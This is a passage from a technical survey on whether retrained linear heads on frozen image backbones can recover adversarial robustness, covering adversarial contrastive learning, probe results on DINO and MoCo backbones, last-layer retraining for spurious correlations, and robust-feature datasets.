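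Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, traced the remaining weakness to another distribution shift, between the altered training images and the unaltered test images. By their measure, the alterations used in contrastive learning move CIFAR-10 training images six times as far from the test images as the mild ones used in supervised adversarial training. Heavy cropping can even turn images of different classes into the same black or white patch. Weaker alterations reduce the shift but harm contrastive learning, which needs strong ones to group images of the same class. The best fixed alteration strength reached 41.79% robust accuracy.

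Their method, DynACL, begins with strong alterations and gradually weakens them. DynACL++ adds a training stage that clusters the features and uses the clusters as labels for a short round of adversarial training. With a natural head, it reached 46.46% under AutoAttack, compared with 37.62% for ACL and 46.2% for supervised adversarial training of the same architecture. That supervised baseline is the original recipe of Mądry and colleagues on a ResNet-18, and although these backbones match it, they are about 29 points behind the best model in Bunzel's survey.

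Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) refined the approach in *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization* with a penalty called AIR, which discourages the relation between an image and its perturbed version from depending on how the image was altered. They also tested each backbone with both kinds of head and with adversarial full fine-tuning. All results in the table are for ResNet-18 under AutoAttack at 8/255. STL-10 is a ten-class photograph dataset with only 5,000 labelled training images.

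| Pretraining method | Pretraining data → target task | Natural head | Adversarial head | Adversarial full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10 | 37.39% | 40.61% | 49.42% |
| DynACL | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10 | 45.05% | 45.65% | 50.52% |
| DynACL with AIR | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10 | 45.17% | 46.01% | 50.60% |
| DynACL with AIR | CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-100 | 20.45% | 21.23% | 25.34% |
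| DynACL with AIR | STL-10 → STL-10 | 47.66% | 48.89% | 48.10% |
| ACL | CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 18.72% | 26.92% | 44.07% |
| DynACL with AIR | CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 25.63% | 29.32% | 47.92% |

When the pretraining and target data are both CIFAR-10, an adversarial head improves robust accuracy over a natural one by 3.2 points with ACL but by less than one point with DynACL. AIR hardly changes robust accuracy, but it reduces the clean accuracy lost by using an adversarial head instead of a natural one, from 2.5 points with DynACL to 0.7.

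These figures also bear on the disagreement between Shafahi and colleagues and Carletti and colleagues. They were measured with Carletti's architecture and Shafahi's norm and budget, and a natural head again loses little robustness on the pretraining dataset. This fits the explanation that harsh L2 budgets caused the large losses Carletti and colleagues reported, although contrastive backbones may behave differently from supervised ones.

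The choice of head matters again when the dataset changes. When an ACL backbone is transferred from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, the adversarial head gains 8.2 points over the natural one, and full fine-tuning gains another 17. With DynACL and AIR, full fine-tuning beats the adversarial head by 4.6 points when the backbone was pretrained on CIFAR-10 and by 18.6 when it was pretrained on CIFAR-100. On STL-10, the adversarial head is slightly better than full fine-tuning. A plausible reason is that STL-10 has few labels, as in the low-data experiments of Shafahi and colleagues.

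An adversarially trained head is usually more robust than a naturally trained one, but one published result shows the opposite. Rahamim and Naeh (2022), in *Robustness Through Cognitive Dissociation Mitigation in Contrastive Adversarial Training*, pretrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a contrastive method that uses labels. Under PGD-10 at 8/255, the naturally trained head had 60.4% accuracy and the adversarially trained head had 50.7%. The adversarially trained head was also about ten points less accurate on clean images.

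This is hard to reconcile with the convexity of head training. The natural head's weights are also available to adversarial training, so the optimal adversarial head cannot have a higher worst-case loss on the training images than the natural head. Either the adversarial head was far from its optimum, or its lower loss did not translate into accuracy on test images, or PGD overestimated the natural head's robustness.

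There are signs that the attack's gradient vanished. A network that Rahamim and Naeh trained with the contrastive loss and no adversarial images kept 18.3% accuracy under the same attack, while a conventionally trained one kept 0.0%. Increasing the PGD steps to 100 left the main result at 60.03%, but extra steps do not help when the gradient has vanished. AutoAttack or a loss that does not saturate would be a much better test of the 60.4% result.

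## Results on standard backbones

New heads on standard backbones classify clean images well but lose almost all their accuracy under attack at the usual budgets. Most of the published evidence comes from natural heads. Adversarial heads are a better test of how much robustness the features can support, but fewer papers report results for them on standard backbones.

### Natural heads at the usual budgets

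Shafahi and colleagues ran each of their six transfer experiments with a standard backbone as well as a robust one. On backbones trained on CIFAR data, every natural head scored 0.00% under PGD-20 at 8/255. On an ImageNet backbone attacked at 5/255, the heads scored 0.01% on CIFAR-10 and 0.05% on CIFAR-100, and both scores fell to 0.00% when the attack used the Carlini–Wagner loss.

The features did contain information about the classes. The CIFAR-10 head on ImageNet features had 90.49% clean accuracy, and in all six experiments clean accuracy was 2 to 15 points higher with the standard backbone than with the robust one.

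Larger and newer backbones give the same result. In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) fitted natural linear heads to DINO and DINOv2, two predecessors of DINOv3. DINO learns without labels by training a network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself when the two are given differently altered versions of the same image. They attacked each classifier with two 20-step attacks at 8/255. The full attack uses gradients through the head to raise the classifier's loss. The feature attack ignores the head and moves the features as far as possible from their clean position, the same method used to compute the adversarial sensitivity score.

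| Backbone | Target task | Clean accuracy | Feature attack | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10 | 94% | 1% | 0% |
| DINOv2, ViT-B/14 | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 4% | 0% |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-100 | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| DINOv2, ViT-B/14 | CIFAR-100 | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | STL-10 | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| DINOv2, ViT-B/14 | STL-10 | 99% | 20% | 0% |

The 20% on STL-10 is an artefact of the weaker attack, since the same head has 0% accuracy under the full attack. The gap between the two attacks can be much wider. Kowalczuk and colleagues also fine-tuned DINO on ImageNet with DeACL, a method that trains the backbone to keep its features stable under attack. A natural CIFAR-10 head on this backbone kept 73% accuracy under the feature attack but only 2% under the full attack. On STL-10, whose photographs come from ImageNet, a natural head kept 23% under the full attack.

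All these heads were trained only on clean images, so their failure does not show that the features are useless under attack. On some of Carletti and colleagues' robust backbones, a natural head reached less than half of the robustness that another linear head could reach. There could be a similar gap on a standard backbone where the natural head scores zero, but finding it requires training a head against attacks.

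### Adversarial heads

Davchev, Korres and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning*, tested all four combinations of backbone and head with one architecture, one pair of datasets and one attack. They trained ResNet-56 networks on CIFAR-100, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer for CIFAR-10. The attack budget was 8/256, and the training attack used seven PGD steps. For adversarial training, they minimised the average of the clean loss and the loss under attack.

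| Backbone | Head training | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Natural | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| Standard | Adversarial | 52.2% | 0.0% |
| Robust | Natural | 64.9% | 12.0% |
| Robust | Adversarial | 61.3% | 20.3% |

Adversarial head training lowered clean accuracy by 21 points on the standard backbone without improving robustness. On the robust backbone, it lowered clean accuracy by less than 4 points and raised robust accuracy by more than 8. Robustness was achievable from the standard backbone, since adversarially retraining all the weights reached 39.2% robust accuracy.

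Hua and colleagues ran the same test on larger networks. They adversarially trained heads at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and Caltech256 on ViT-B and Swin-B backbones with standard ImageNet pretraining. Every head stayed below 5% accuracy under PGD-10. The positive controls, heads trained the same way on robust versions of the two architectures, reached 36% to 54%.

PGD-10 is a weak attack, but a stronger one could only lower these accuracies. A poorly chosen learning rate is a more plausible source of error, but it would have to account for a gap of at least 30 points on both datasets.

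### Why a score of zero is not the best possible score

A linear head that always predicts "cat" is right on 10% of CIFAR-10 test images, whatever the attacker does. A linear head on any backbone can therefore reach at least 10% robust accuracy on this dataset, so the 0.0% that Davchev and colleagues measured and the CIFAR-10 scores below 5% in Hua and colleagues' experiment cannot be the best possible.

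The training loss explains how a trained head can do worse than a constant guess. A head with all weights at zero gives each of the ten classes equal probability, so its cross-entropy loss is log 10, or about 2.30, under any attack. If the features contain no robust signal, moving far from this head does little to reduce the adversarial loss. But a head with tiny, non-zero weights has nearly the same loss, and an attacker can change almost all its decisions because its scores are close together. In Davchev and colleagues' version, using brittle features also lowers the clean half of the loss.

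These results show that adversarial training found nothing more robust than a constant guess, not that the best robust accuracy is zero. Robust accuracy alone cannot show whether training failed or no linear head has a much lower worst-case loss. The final worst-case loss on the training images would help distinguish the two. If a converged head has a loss close to 2.30 under a strong attack, the convexity argument given earlier implies that no other linear head has a much lower one.

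### Heads that learn to recognise the attack

In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO*, Rando, Naimi and colleagues (2022) tried to defend a frozen DINO ViT-S/16 by retraining only its classification head. The head sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and insects. A linear head did not generalise properly under adversarial training, so they used a network with three hidden layers instead. This network worked at small attack budgets, but its accuracy fell sharply as the budget grew.

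Even at small budgets, where adversarial training succeeded, it had little accuracy to recover. At a budget of 0.001 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the original linear head, trained only on clean images, still had 89.2% accuracy under attack, about eight points below its clean accuracy of 97.3%.

In the same paper, Rando and colleagues attacked the original classifier at 0.03, close to 8/255, and trained a new linear head on the features of this fixed set of attacked images, using the correct labels. The new head classified 99.86% of attacked validation images correctly but only 0.61% of clean ones, far below the 11% that guessing would give.

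The fresh head in the two-feature example behaved the same way. It learned to undo a shift that the attacker had aimed at the old head, and this correction introduces an error on clean images, which don't have the shift.

Training on a mixture of clean and attacked images removed this side effect. The new classifier had 93.3% accuracy on clean images and 98.7% on attacked ones, and Rando and colleagues recommend this as the best of their defences. But they computed the perturbations in those attacked images against the undefended classifier. Perturbations computed on a different DINO network already lowered accuracy to 66.0%. Rando and colleagues leave attacks on the new head to future work, so none of these figures is a reliable estimate of robust accuracy.

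### Budgets of one brightness level or less

At much smaller budgets, standard features retain some accuracy even with a natural head. Rando and colleagues used PGD to attack four ImageNet classifiers at a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level. Accuracy was 49.6% for DINO ViT-S/16, 56.8% for DINO ViT-B/16, 47.7% for a supervised ViT-B/16 and 43.9% for a supervised ResNet-50. At a budget of 0.03, none exceeded 0.7%.

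Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, cover part of the range between these budgets. They compared a supervised ResNet-50 backbone with ResNet-50 backbones trained on ImageNet using seven self-supervised methods. Their main tests used natural linear heads on ImageNet and nine other datasets. For PGD, they used L-infinity budgets of 0.25 and 1 but did not give the unit.

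The perturbation budgets are almost certainly in units of 1/255. At a budget of 0.25, their two DINO vision transformers score 51.0% and 57.9%. Rando and colleagues measured very similar accuracies for DINO networks, 49.6% and 56.8%, at a budget of 0.001, which is 0.255/255. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.25 would let the attacker change every value by a quarter of its full range, and accuracies this high would be implausible.

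The table shows results under 40-step PGD for the supervised backbone and MoCo v3, a contrastive method that performed best in the paper's overall comparison. Caltech-101 contains photographs of objects, DTD has textures, and Stanford Cars requires the head to identify the exact model of a car.

| Target task | Backbone | Clean accuracy | 0.25/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | MoCo v3 | 74.57% | 42.56% | 0.82% |
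| ImageNet | Supervised | 76.13% | 35.39% | 0.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo v3 | 94.67% | 34.44% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | Supervised | 91.40% | 36.51% | 0.00% |
| Caltech-101 | MoCo v3 | 92.89% | 79.81% | 14.79% |
| Caltech-101 | Supervised | 90.25% | 59.24% | 1.19% |
| DTD | MoCo v3 | 75.43% | 51.17% | 5.96% |
| DTD | Supervised | 72.13% | 40.27% | 2.93% |
| Stanford Cars | MoCo v3 | 63.61% | 15.50% | 0.00% |
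| Stanford Cars | Supervised | 47.10% | 1.67% | 0.07% |

All ten heads lose accuracy under a perturbation of a quarter of a brightness level, and nine of them keep less than 6% at one full level. The quarter-level results have limited practical meaning because an ordinary image file stores only whole brightness levels, so rounding would erase the perturbation. One level is the smallest change an attacker could save in such a file.

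Robustness also depends on the task. The MoCo v3 head keeps almost 15% accuracy at 1/255 on Caltech-101 and none on Stanford Cars. A plausible reason is that a chair and a starfish differ in many large-scale ways, while two car models may differ only in details that a tiny perturbation can imitate.

### Pretraining method and scale

Çağatan and colleagues conclude that self-supervised backbones are generally more robust than the supervised one. Their main evidence is average accuracy over 34 attacks, which on ImageNet is 40.5% for MoCo v3 and 34.5% for the supervised network. This average is not a robust accuracy, because a classifier has to withstand the worst perturbation, not just a typical one. Some of the attacks are very weak. One that changes a single pixel leaves MoCo v3 with 72.6% accuracy, only two points below its clean accuracy. Others apply one fixed perturbation to every image.

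At least one attack in the average fails in a way that favours self-supervised backbones. On CIFAR-10, all seven self-supervised backbones have higher accuracy under the single-step FGSM attack at 1/255 than at 0.25/255. SimCLR, another contrastive method, rises from 37.9% to 59.9%. True robust accuracy cannot increase with the budget, since the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. Under PGD at 1/255, these heads have at most 0.03% accuracy.

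Under PGD alone, whether a backbone was trained with labels is a poor predictor of its probe's robustness. At 0.25/255 on ImageNet, four self-supervised backbones score between 39.8% and 42.6%, above the supervised network's 35.4%, but the other three score only 26% to 27%. On CIFAR-10, the supervised backbone has the highest accuracy of all eight.

The method and training recipe matter more. Successive versions of MoCo reach 18.0%, 24.1% and 42.6% on ImageNet at 0.25/255. SwAV, a clustering-based method, improves from 19.1% after 100 epochs of pretraining to 26.7% after 800. At 1/255, however, none of these networks reaches 1%.

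Architecture can slightly extend the range of perturbation sizes over which a probe stays accurate. At 1/255, the DINO ViT-B keeps 8.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 0.1% for the DINO ResNet-50. The ViT-B also has about four times as many parameters, so this comparison does not separate the effect of size from that of architecture. Size alone is not enough, since the MoCo v3 ViT-B keeps only 1.1%.

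In the one published comparison, pretraining on more data did not help adversarial heads either. Hua and colleagues repeated their experiment with CLIP, a backbone trained to match images with their captions on a far larger dataset than ImageNet. CLIP was no more robust than the standard ImageNet backbones and far less robust than the adversarially trained ones. Adversarial pretraining without labels is more promising. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, fine-tuned models pretrained this way and gained 3.83 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 over ordinary end-to-end adversarial training.

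Better accuracy under natural changes to images also does not establish adversarial robustness. Siméoni and colleagues report that, with linear heads, DINOv3 improves on DINOv2 by 13 points on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings, and by 10 points on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renderings. But DINOv2 also did well on such tests, and its linear heads have zero accuracy under adversarial perturbations of size 8/255.

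*PaliGemma*, a model that answers questions about images, uses a frozen image-text backbone called SigLIP. *Dithering Defense* (2026) argues that adversarially training this backbone would require retraining the entire model, and proposes altering the input image instead. Results from that defence would not show how much robustness a linear head can extract from SigLIP's features.

### Vulnerability across tasks and between head and backbone

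Testing a backbone once on ImageNet can predict how vulnerable its heads will be on other datasets, but only while the backbone stays frozen. Çağatan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.93 between the relative loss of accuracy on ImageNet and the average loss on the other datasets with linear heads. For attacks tailored to individual images, the correlation was 0.79. After full fine-tuning, it fell to 0.12.

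With only eight backbones, these correlations are uncertain, and they have the same problems as the averages over weak attacks. If the eight are ranked by accuracy under 40-step PGD at 0.25/255, the correlation between the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 rankings is about 0.66. The main exception is the supervised backbone, which ranks fifth on ImageNet and first on CIFAR-10. At 1/255, the CIFAR-10 accuracies are all so close to zero that their ranking means little.

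Çağatan and colleagues also tried to determine whether the head or the backbone causes the vulnerability. They attacked images with FGSM at 0.25/255 and compared how much the scores ℓ and the features f changed:

$$D=\frac{\operatorname{mean}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\operatorname{mean}\big(1-\cos(f,f_{\text{adv}})\big)},\qquad M=\frac{\operatorname{mean}\|\ell-\ell_{\text{adv}}\|_2}{\operatorname{mean}\|f-f_{\text{adv}}\|_2}.$$

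D compares changes in direction, and M compares distances. If D is above 1, the attack turns the scores further than the features, so the head amplifies the change in direction. On CIFAR-10, SwAV has a D of 3.1 and loses 79% of its clean accuracy, while SimCLR has a D of 1.5 and loses 58%. Across the eight backbones, a linear regression on D and M explains 56% to 85% of the variance in accuracy loss, depending on the dataset. The paper takes this as a sign that instability in the head dominates under FGSM.

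This evidence is weak. With only eight data points, two unrelated predictors would explain about 29% of the variance on average by chance. M also depends on the scale of the head, since doubling all the head's weights doubles M without changing any decision. The paper also interprets D inconsistently, because its table labels high ratios "backbone dominant" while its text attributes them to the head.

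More importantly, both ratios describe only one natural head on each backbone. A high D could mean that the head gives too much weight to brittle directions, which a better head would fix, or that every direction separating the classes is brittle, which no linear head could fix. Training a head adversarially on the same features at 0.25/255 would help distinguish these explanations.

Hardly any published work has trained adversarial heads on standard features at small budgets. Hua et al. and Davchev et al. trained theirs at about 8/255, where the evidence against standard features is strongest. Natural heads still have substantial accuracy at 0.25/255 and sometimes a little at 1/255, so a better head would be most likely to help at budgets between 0.25/255 and about 2/255. An improvement there would need confirmation with AutoAttack.

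## Is robust information present but unused?

A new linear head can improve a standard backbone's near-zero robust accuracy only if the features contain robust class information to which the original head gives too little weight. Robust accuracy could also be near zero because only a non-linear head can use the robust information, because an attacker can overwrite all the class information in the features, or because the features contain no class information.

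### Four cases and how to separate them

The table lists the results that ideal measurements would give in each case at a fixed perturbation budget. "Low" means no better than always predicting the same class.

| Class information in the features | Clean accuracy of the best head | Robust accuracy of the original head | Robust accuracy of the best linear head | Robust accuracy of the best non-linear head |
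|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustly linearly decodable, but ignored by the original head | High | Low | High | High |
| Robustly decodable only by a non-linear head | High | Low | Low | High |
| Decodable on clean inputs only | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Absent | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The original head has low robust accuracy in every row, so this measure cannot be used to tell the cases apart. Low clean accuracy identifies the case where the information is absent, because a head that fails on unperturbed images also fails under attack. Standard backbones have high clean accuracy, so they do not fall into this case.

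Adversarial linear probing distinguishes robust information that the original head ignores from the other three cases. A high score under a strong attack shows that the features contain such information. A low score is convincing evidence against it only if training converged, or if the bound from fixed perturbations shows that every linear head has a high loss.

An experimenter can train a non-linear head against attacks to distinguish information that needs a non-linear head from information that is decodable only on clean inputs. Success and failure are both less reliable evidence here than with a linear head. Training is no longer convex, so the head may fail because it reached a poor local minimum. A deep head can also mask its gradients, so it may appear robust only because the attack failed.

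A search for collisions avoids training a head altogether. Take two images x and x′ with different labels, and look for allowed perturbations that bring their features together:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\;\|\delta'\|\le\varepsilon}\big\|g(x+\delta)-g(x'+\delta')\big\|_2 .$$

If the minimum is zero, no head of any kind is robust on both images. A numerical search usually stops at a small nonzero distance d. If a head's scores change by at most K per unit of distance, they differ by at most Kd between the two points, so only a very steep head could separate them.

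Whether a backbone holds unused robust information can depend on the image and the perturbation budget. The same backbone might hold information that a linear layer can decode robustly under perturbations of a quarter of a brightness level, but none at eight levels.

### Deep feature reweighting

In the well-studied problem of spurious correlations, a new last layer recovers information that the original one made little use of. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but doesn't define the class, such as the background of an animal photograph. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that networks that rely on such patterns often learn the relevant features too.

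Kirichenko and colleagues' main example is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird against the wrong kind of background, so a network can do well by relying mostly on the background. Kirichenko and colleagues call their method deep feature reweighting.

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the training data. For Waterbirds, they started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.
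2. Divide a separate, held-out set into groups by label and background. Keep the whole of the smallest group and draw equally many images from each of the others, so that the background no longer predicts the label.
3. Freeze the backbone, discard the head, and fit a new one to the balanced features by logistic regression. An L1 penalty sets many of its weights to exactly zero, which helps because the balanced set is small compared with the number of features.
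4. Repeat this for ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.
5. Measure the accuracy on each group of test images. The lowest of these figures is the worst-group accuracy.

The table compares the new head with the original one and with Group DRO, which trains the whole network to do well on its worst group and needs a group label for every training example. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and blond men make up only 1% of the data. MultiNLI and CivilComments are text datasets.

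| Dataset | Original head, worst group (mean) | New head, worst group (mean) | Group DRO, worst group (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 92.9% (94.2%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.3% (91.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% (82.8%) | 74.7% (82.1%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 70.1% (87.2%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

The new head raises worst-group accuracy by 18 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA, but lowers mean accuracy by about four points on each. It comes within three points of Group DRO on all four datasets, even though Group DRO can change every weight. The backbone therefore already contained most of the information that matters for the worst group.

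Another experiment supports this reading. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no mismatched backgrounds. The network's worst-group accuracy was only 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%.

ImageNet pretraining may have supplied the bird features in that experiment, but a second set of tests used no pretraining. Each image had an easy handwritten digit in its top half and a harder object in its bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%. Yet a new linear head could recognise the bottom half with high accuracy when that half showed another digit or an item of clothing. It was less accurate when the bottom half showed a car or a truck, so a simple and perfectly predictive shortcut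 can keep a network from learning a difficult feature properly.

A new head also recovers only part of what a network can learn about shape. Standard ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new head on ImageNet images repainted in artistic styles, which removes the useful texture. The share of images with conflicting shape and texture that the network classified by shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. A network trained entirely on the repainted images reached 81.4%.

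### What later work changed

The balance of the held-out data matters more than the retraining itself. Earlier studies had found gains even when the held-out set seemed as unbalanced as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found no improvement when the two sets had the same group balance, but a sharp rise in worst-group accuracy when the held-out set was better balanced. Two methods that appeared to work without group labels had balanced the groups indirectly, one by equalising the classes and the other by giving more weight to examples on which the original network did poorly. The experiments did not support the team's initial suspicion that a head fitted to new images has an advantage because a network's features collapse towards their class averages on the training images but not on new ones.

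Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. In the training set, coloured patches appeared on the skin in nearly half of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones. A new head raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.38% to 85.84%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.29% to 77.72%.

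Le and colleagues then examined individual units in the penultimate layer. The new head had dropped units that responded mainly to patches, but it kept some that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. This evidence comes from activation maps, which Le and colleagues acknowledge may be inaccurate. The new head's accuracy also suggests that patches still affect its predictions. It was 13 points higher on malignant lesions with a patch than without, and 18 points higher on benign ones. Le and colleagues had added the patches to the malignant images artificially, so the head may have learned to distinguish added patches from real ones.

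Some information may never reach the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes towards the end of the network. They fitted a classifier to selected features from all layers and reported significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain why an ordinary head can prefer a spurious feature even when a better one is available. Logistic regression on separable data tends towards the head with the smallest weights that still separates the classes by a fixed margin. Holstege and colleagues rewrite the squared size of the weights as

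$$\|w\|_2^2=\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\hat\lambda_k},$$

where λ̂ₖ is the variance of the features along their k-th principal direction, and vₖ is the head's weight on that direction after rescaling it to variance one. Using a direction with variance 25 costs only a twenty-fifth as much as using one with variance 1. If the background varies more than the bird does in feature space, the head will favour the background.

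Whitening removes this preference by rescaling all directions to equal variance before fitting the head. In a synthetic test with 1,000 training examples, Holstege and colleagues scaled the spurious feature up by a factor of five and made it agree with the label 90% of the time. Without group labels, whitening brought worst-group accuracy close to 100% as long as there were fewer noise features than examples. When every variance is positive, whitening is an invertible linear map, so it helps only by making a better head easier to find.

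### Why it does not carry over to attacks

Write h_W(x) for the class that a head W predicts from the frozen features of x. Deep feature reweighting aims to raise the first of these quantities, and a robust head has to raise the second:

$$\min_G\Pr\big[h_W(x)=y\,\big|\,G\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr\big[h_W(x+\delta)=y\ \text{for all}\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\big].$$

On the left, G ranges over a few fixed groups. The images in each group don't depend on the head, and the held-out set contains examples from every group. Holstege and colleagues make this assumption explicit in their synthetic test, where the training and test data differ only in how often each label occurs with each spurious attribute. On the right, the attacker sees W and then chooses δ separately for each image.

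Suppose a backbone has one feature b for the bird and another c for the background. For a waterbird on water, b = 1 and c = 2. On land, b is still 1 but c is −2. A head that adds the two features misclassifies the bird on land, with a score of −1, while a head reweighted to use only b gets it right. But an attacker who can shift either feature by 1.5 can make the reweighted head fail by changing b itself from 1 to −0.5.

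Balanced data cannot solve this, because brittle features also predict the labels of images outside the training set. Ilyas and colleagues showed this with deliberately mislabelled images. They chose a random target class for each CIFAR-10 training image, perturbed the image within an L2 budget of 0.5 so that a standard network assigned it to that class, and used the target as the new label. Most of the new labels look wrong to a person, but a new network trained on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly. Accuracy was still 43.7% when the target was a fixed function of the true class, which consistently paired the visible content with the wrong label.

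The perturbations therefore contain patterns that also predict the correct class in new, unaltered images. A held-out set of clean photographs will contain the same patterns whether or not its groups are balanced, so an ordinary head fitted to it can be expected to use them. To break the correlation between these brittle patterns and the correct class, the experimenter needs to attack the classifier to produce images in which the patterns indicate the wrong class.

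Those attacked images also become outdated as the head changes, as Rando and colleagues showed in an experiment with a fixed set. Adversarial linear probing generates new attacks each time the head changes, and these are the proper counterpart of the balanced set. Even with this method, Davchev and colleagues gained no robustness by training a new head on a standard backbone, although adversarially retraining all the weights did improve robustness. On Waterbirds, by contrast, training a new head worked as well as retraining all the weights.

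### Robust features in the data

Several experiments suggest that ordinary images contain robust features, which makes it plausible that standard networks learn them. The best known is Ilyas and colleagues' robust dataset. They began with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and built a modified copy x_r of each training image x by minimising

$$\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2,$$

where g is the robust network's backbone. The search started from a different training image, chosen at random, and took 1,000 gradient steps. The result kept the label of x. Since the starting image had nothing to do with that label, the useful content of x_r should come mainly from the features of the robust network.

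Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network's backbone.

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
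| Matched to robust features | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Matched to standard features | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images gave an ordinarily trained network substantial robustness at the smaller budget, though far less than adversarial training did. The robust features came from a robust backbone, and the new network learned all its weights from images that already emphasised them. The result is therefore evidence about the data, not about whether a standard backbone trained on the original images computes the same features.

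Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question even the conclusion about the data. They rebuilt the robust dataset, trained networks on it, and report 14.35% accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack and 12.37% under AutoAttack, both at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. They conclude that robust features alone are not enough to produce a robust model.

The stronger attack explains only two points of the difference from Ilyas and colleagues' 48.20%, and the budget probably explains more. On a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation of 4/255 in every value has an L2 length of about 0.87, more than three times the smaller budget in the table. Ilyas and colleagues also tried up to 2,500 PGD steps and a different loss, and accuracy at L2 0.25 never fell by more than two points. Their result at small budgets therefore looks sound, but it does not extend to the budgets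 at which people usually test robust networks. The training recipe also adds uncertainty, since Li and colleagues found that the choice of data augmentation can greatly affect robustness on these datasets.

Li and colleagues' second objection is that a real feature should be useful to more than one kind of training. They trained backbones on the matched images with labels and with three label-free methods (contrastive learning, filling in hidden parts of an image, and removing noise with a diffusion model), then fitted a natural linear head to each. For the training method that did worst, the table gives the head's clean accuracy as a share of its accuracy when the backbone had trained on ordinary images.

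| Dataset | Images matched to robust features | Images matched to standard features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.67 | 0.13 |

Brittle features from a supervised network are thus of little use to the other methods, and Li and colleagues call them shortcuts specific to one kind of training. But avoiding one method's shortcuts did not make a backbone robust. When the robust images came from a supervised network, the weakest of the four backbones had 0.23% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

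These last tests do use frozen penultimate features, but the backbones were trained on synthetic images and the heads were trained naturally. Li and colleagues define a feature's robustness by the best possible head, and a naturally trained head can be far less robust than that. The 0.23% is therefore weak evidence about how much robust information those backbones contain.

### Selected pixels: a head that does help

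In the simplest setting, a different linear head clearly does improve robustness. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens using the raw pixels. Such a classifier is a linear head on a backbone that outputs the image unchanged. Under an L-infinity attack, its worst-case margin is

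$$y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_1 .$$

Each pixel adds yw_i x_i to the margin, and the attacker can subtract up to ε|w_i|. So on average, a pixel helps only if its correlation with the label, |E[yx_i]|, is greater than ε. Ordinary training also uses pixels below this threshold, because they still improve predictions on clean images.

At a budget of 0.20 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary classifier had 14.95% robust accuracy on test images and the adversarially trained one had 74.65%. The paper lists the second classifier's clean accuracy as only 70.05%, and robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so at least one of those two figures must be wrong. But the gap in robust accuracy is similarly large on the training images, with 13.69% for the ordinary classifier and 76.05% for the adversarially trained one.

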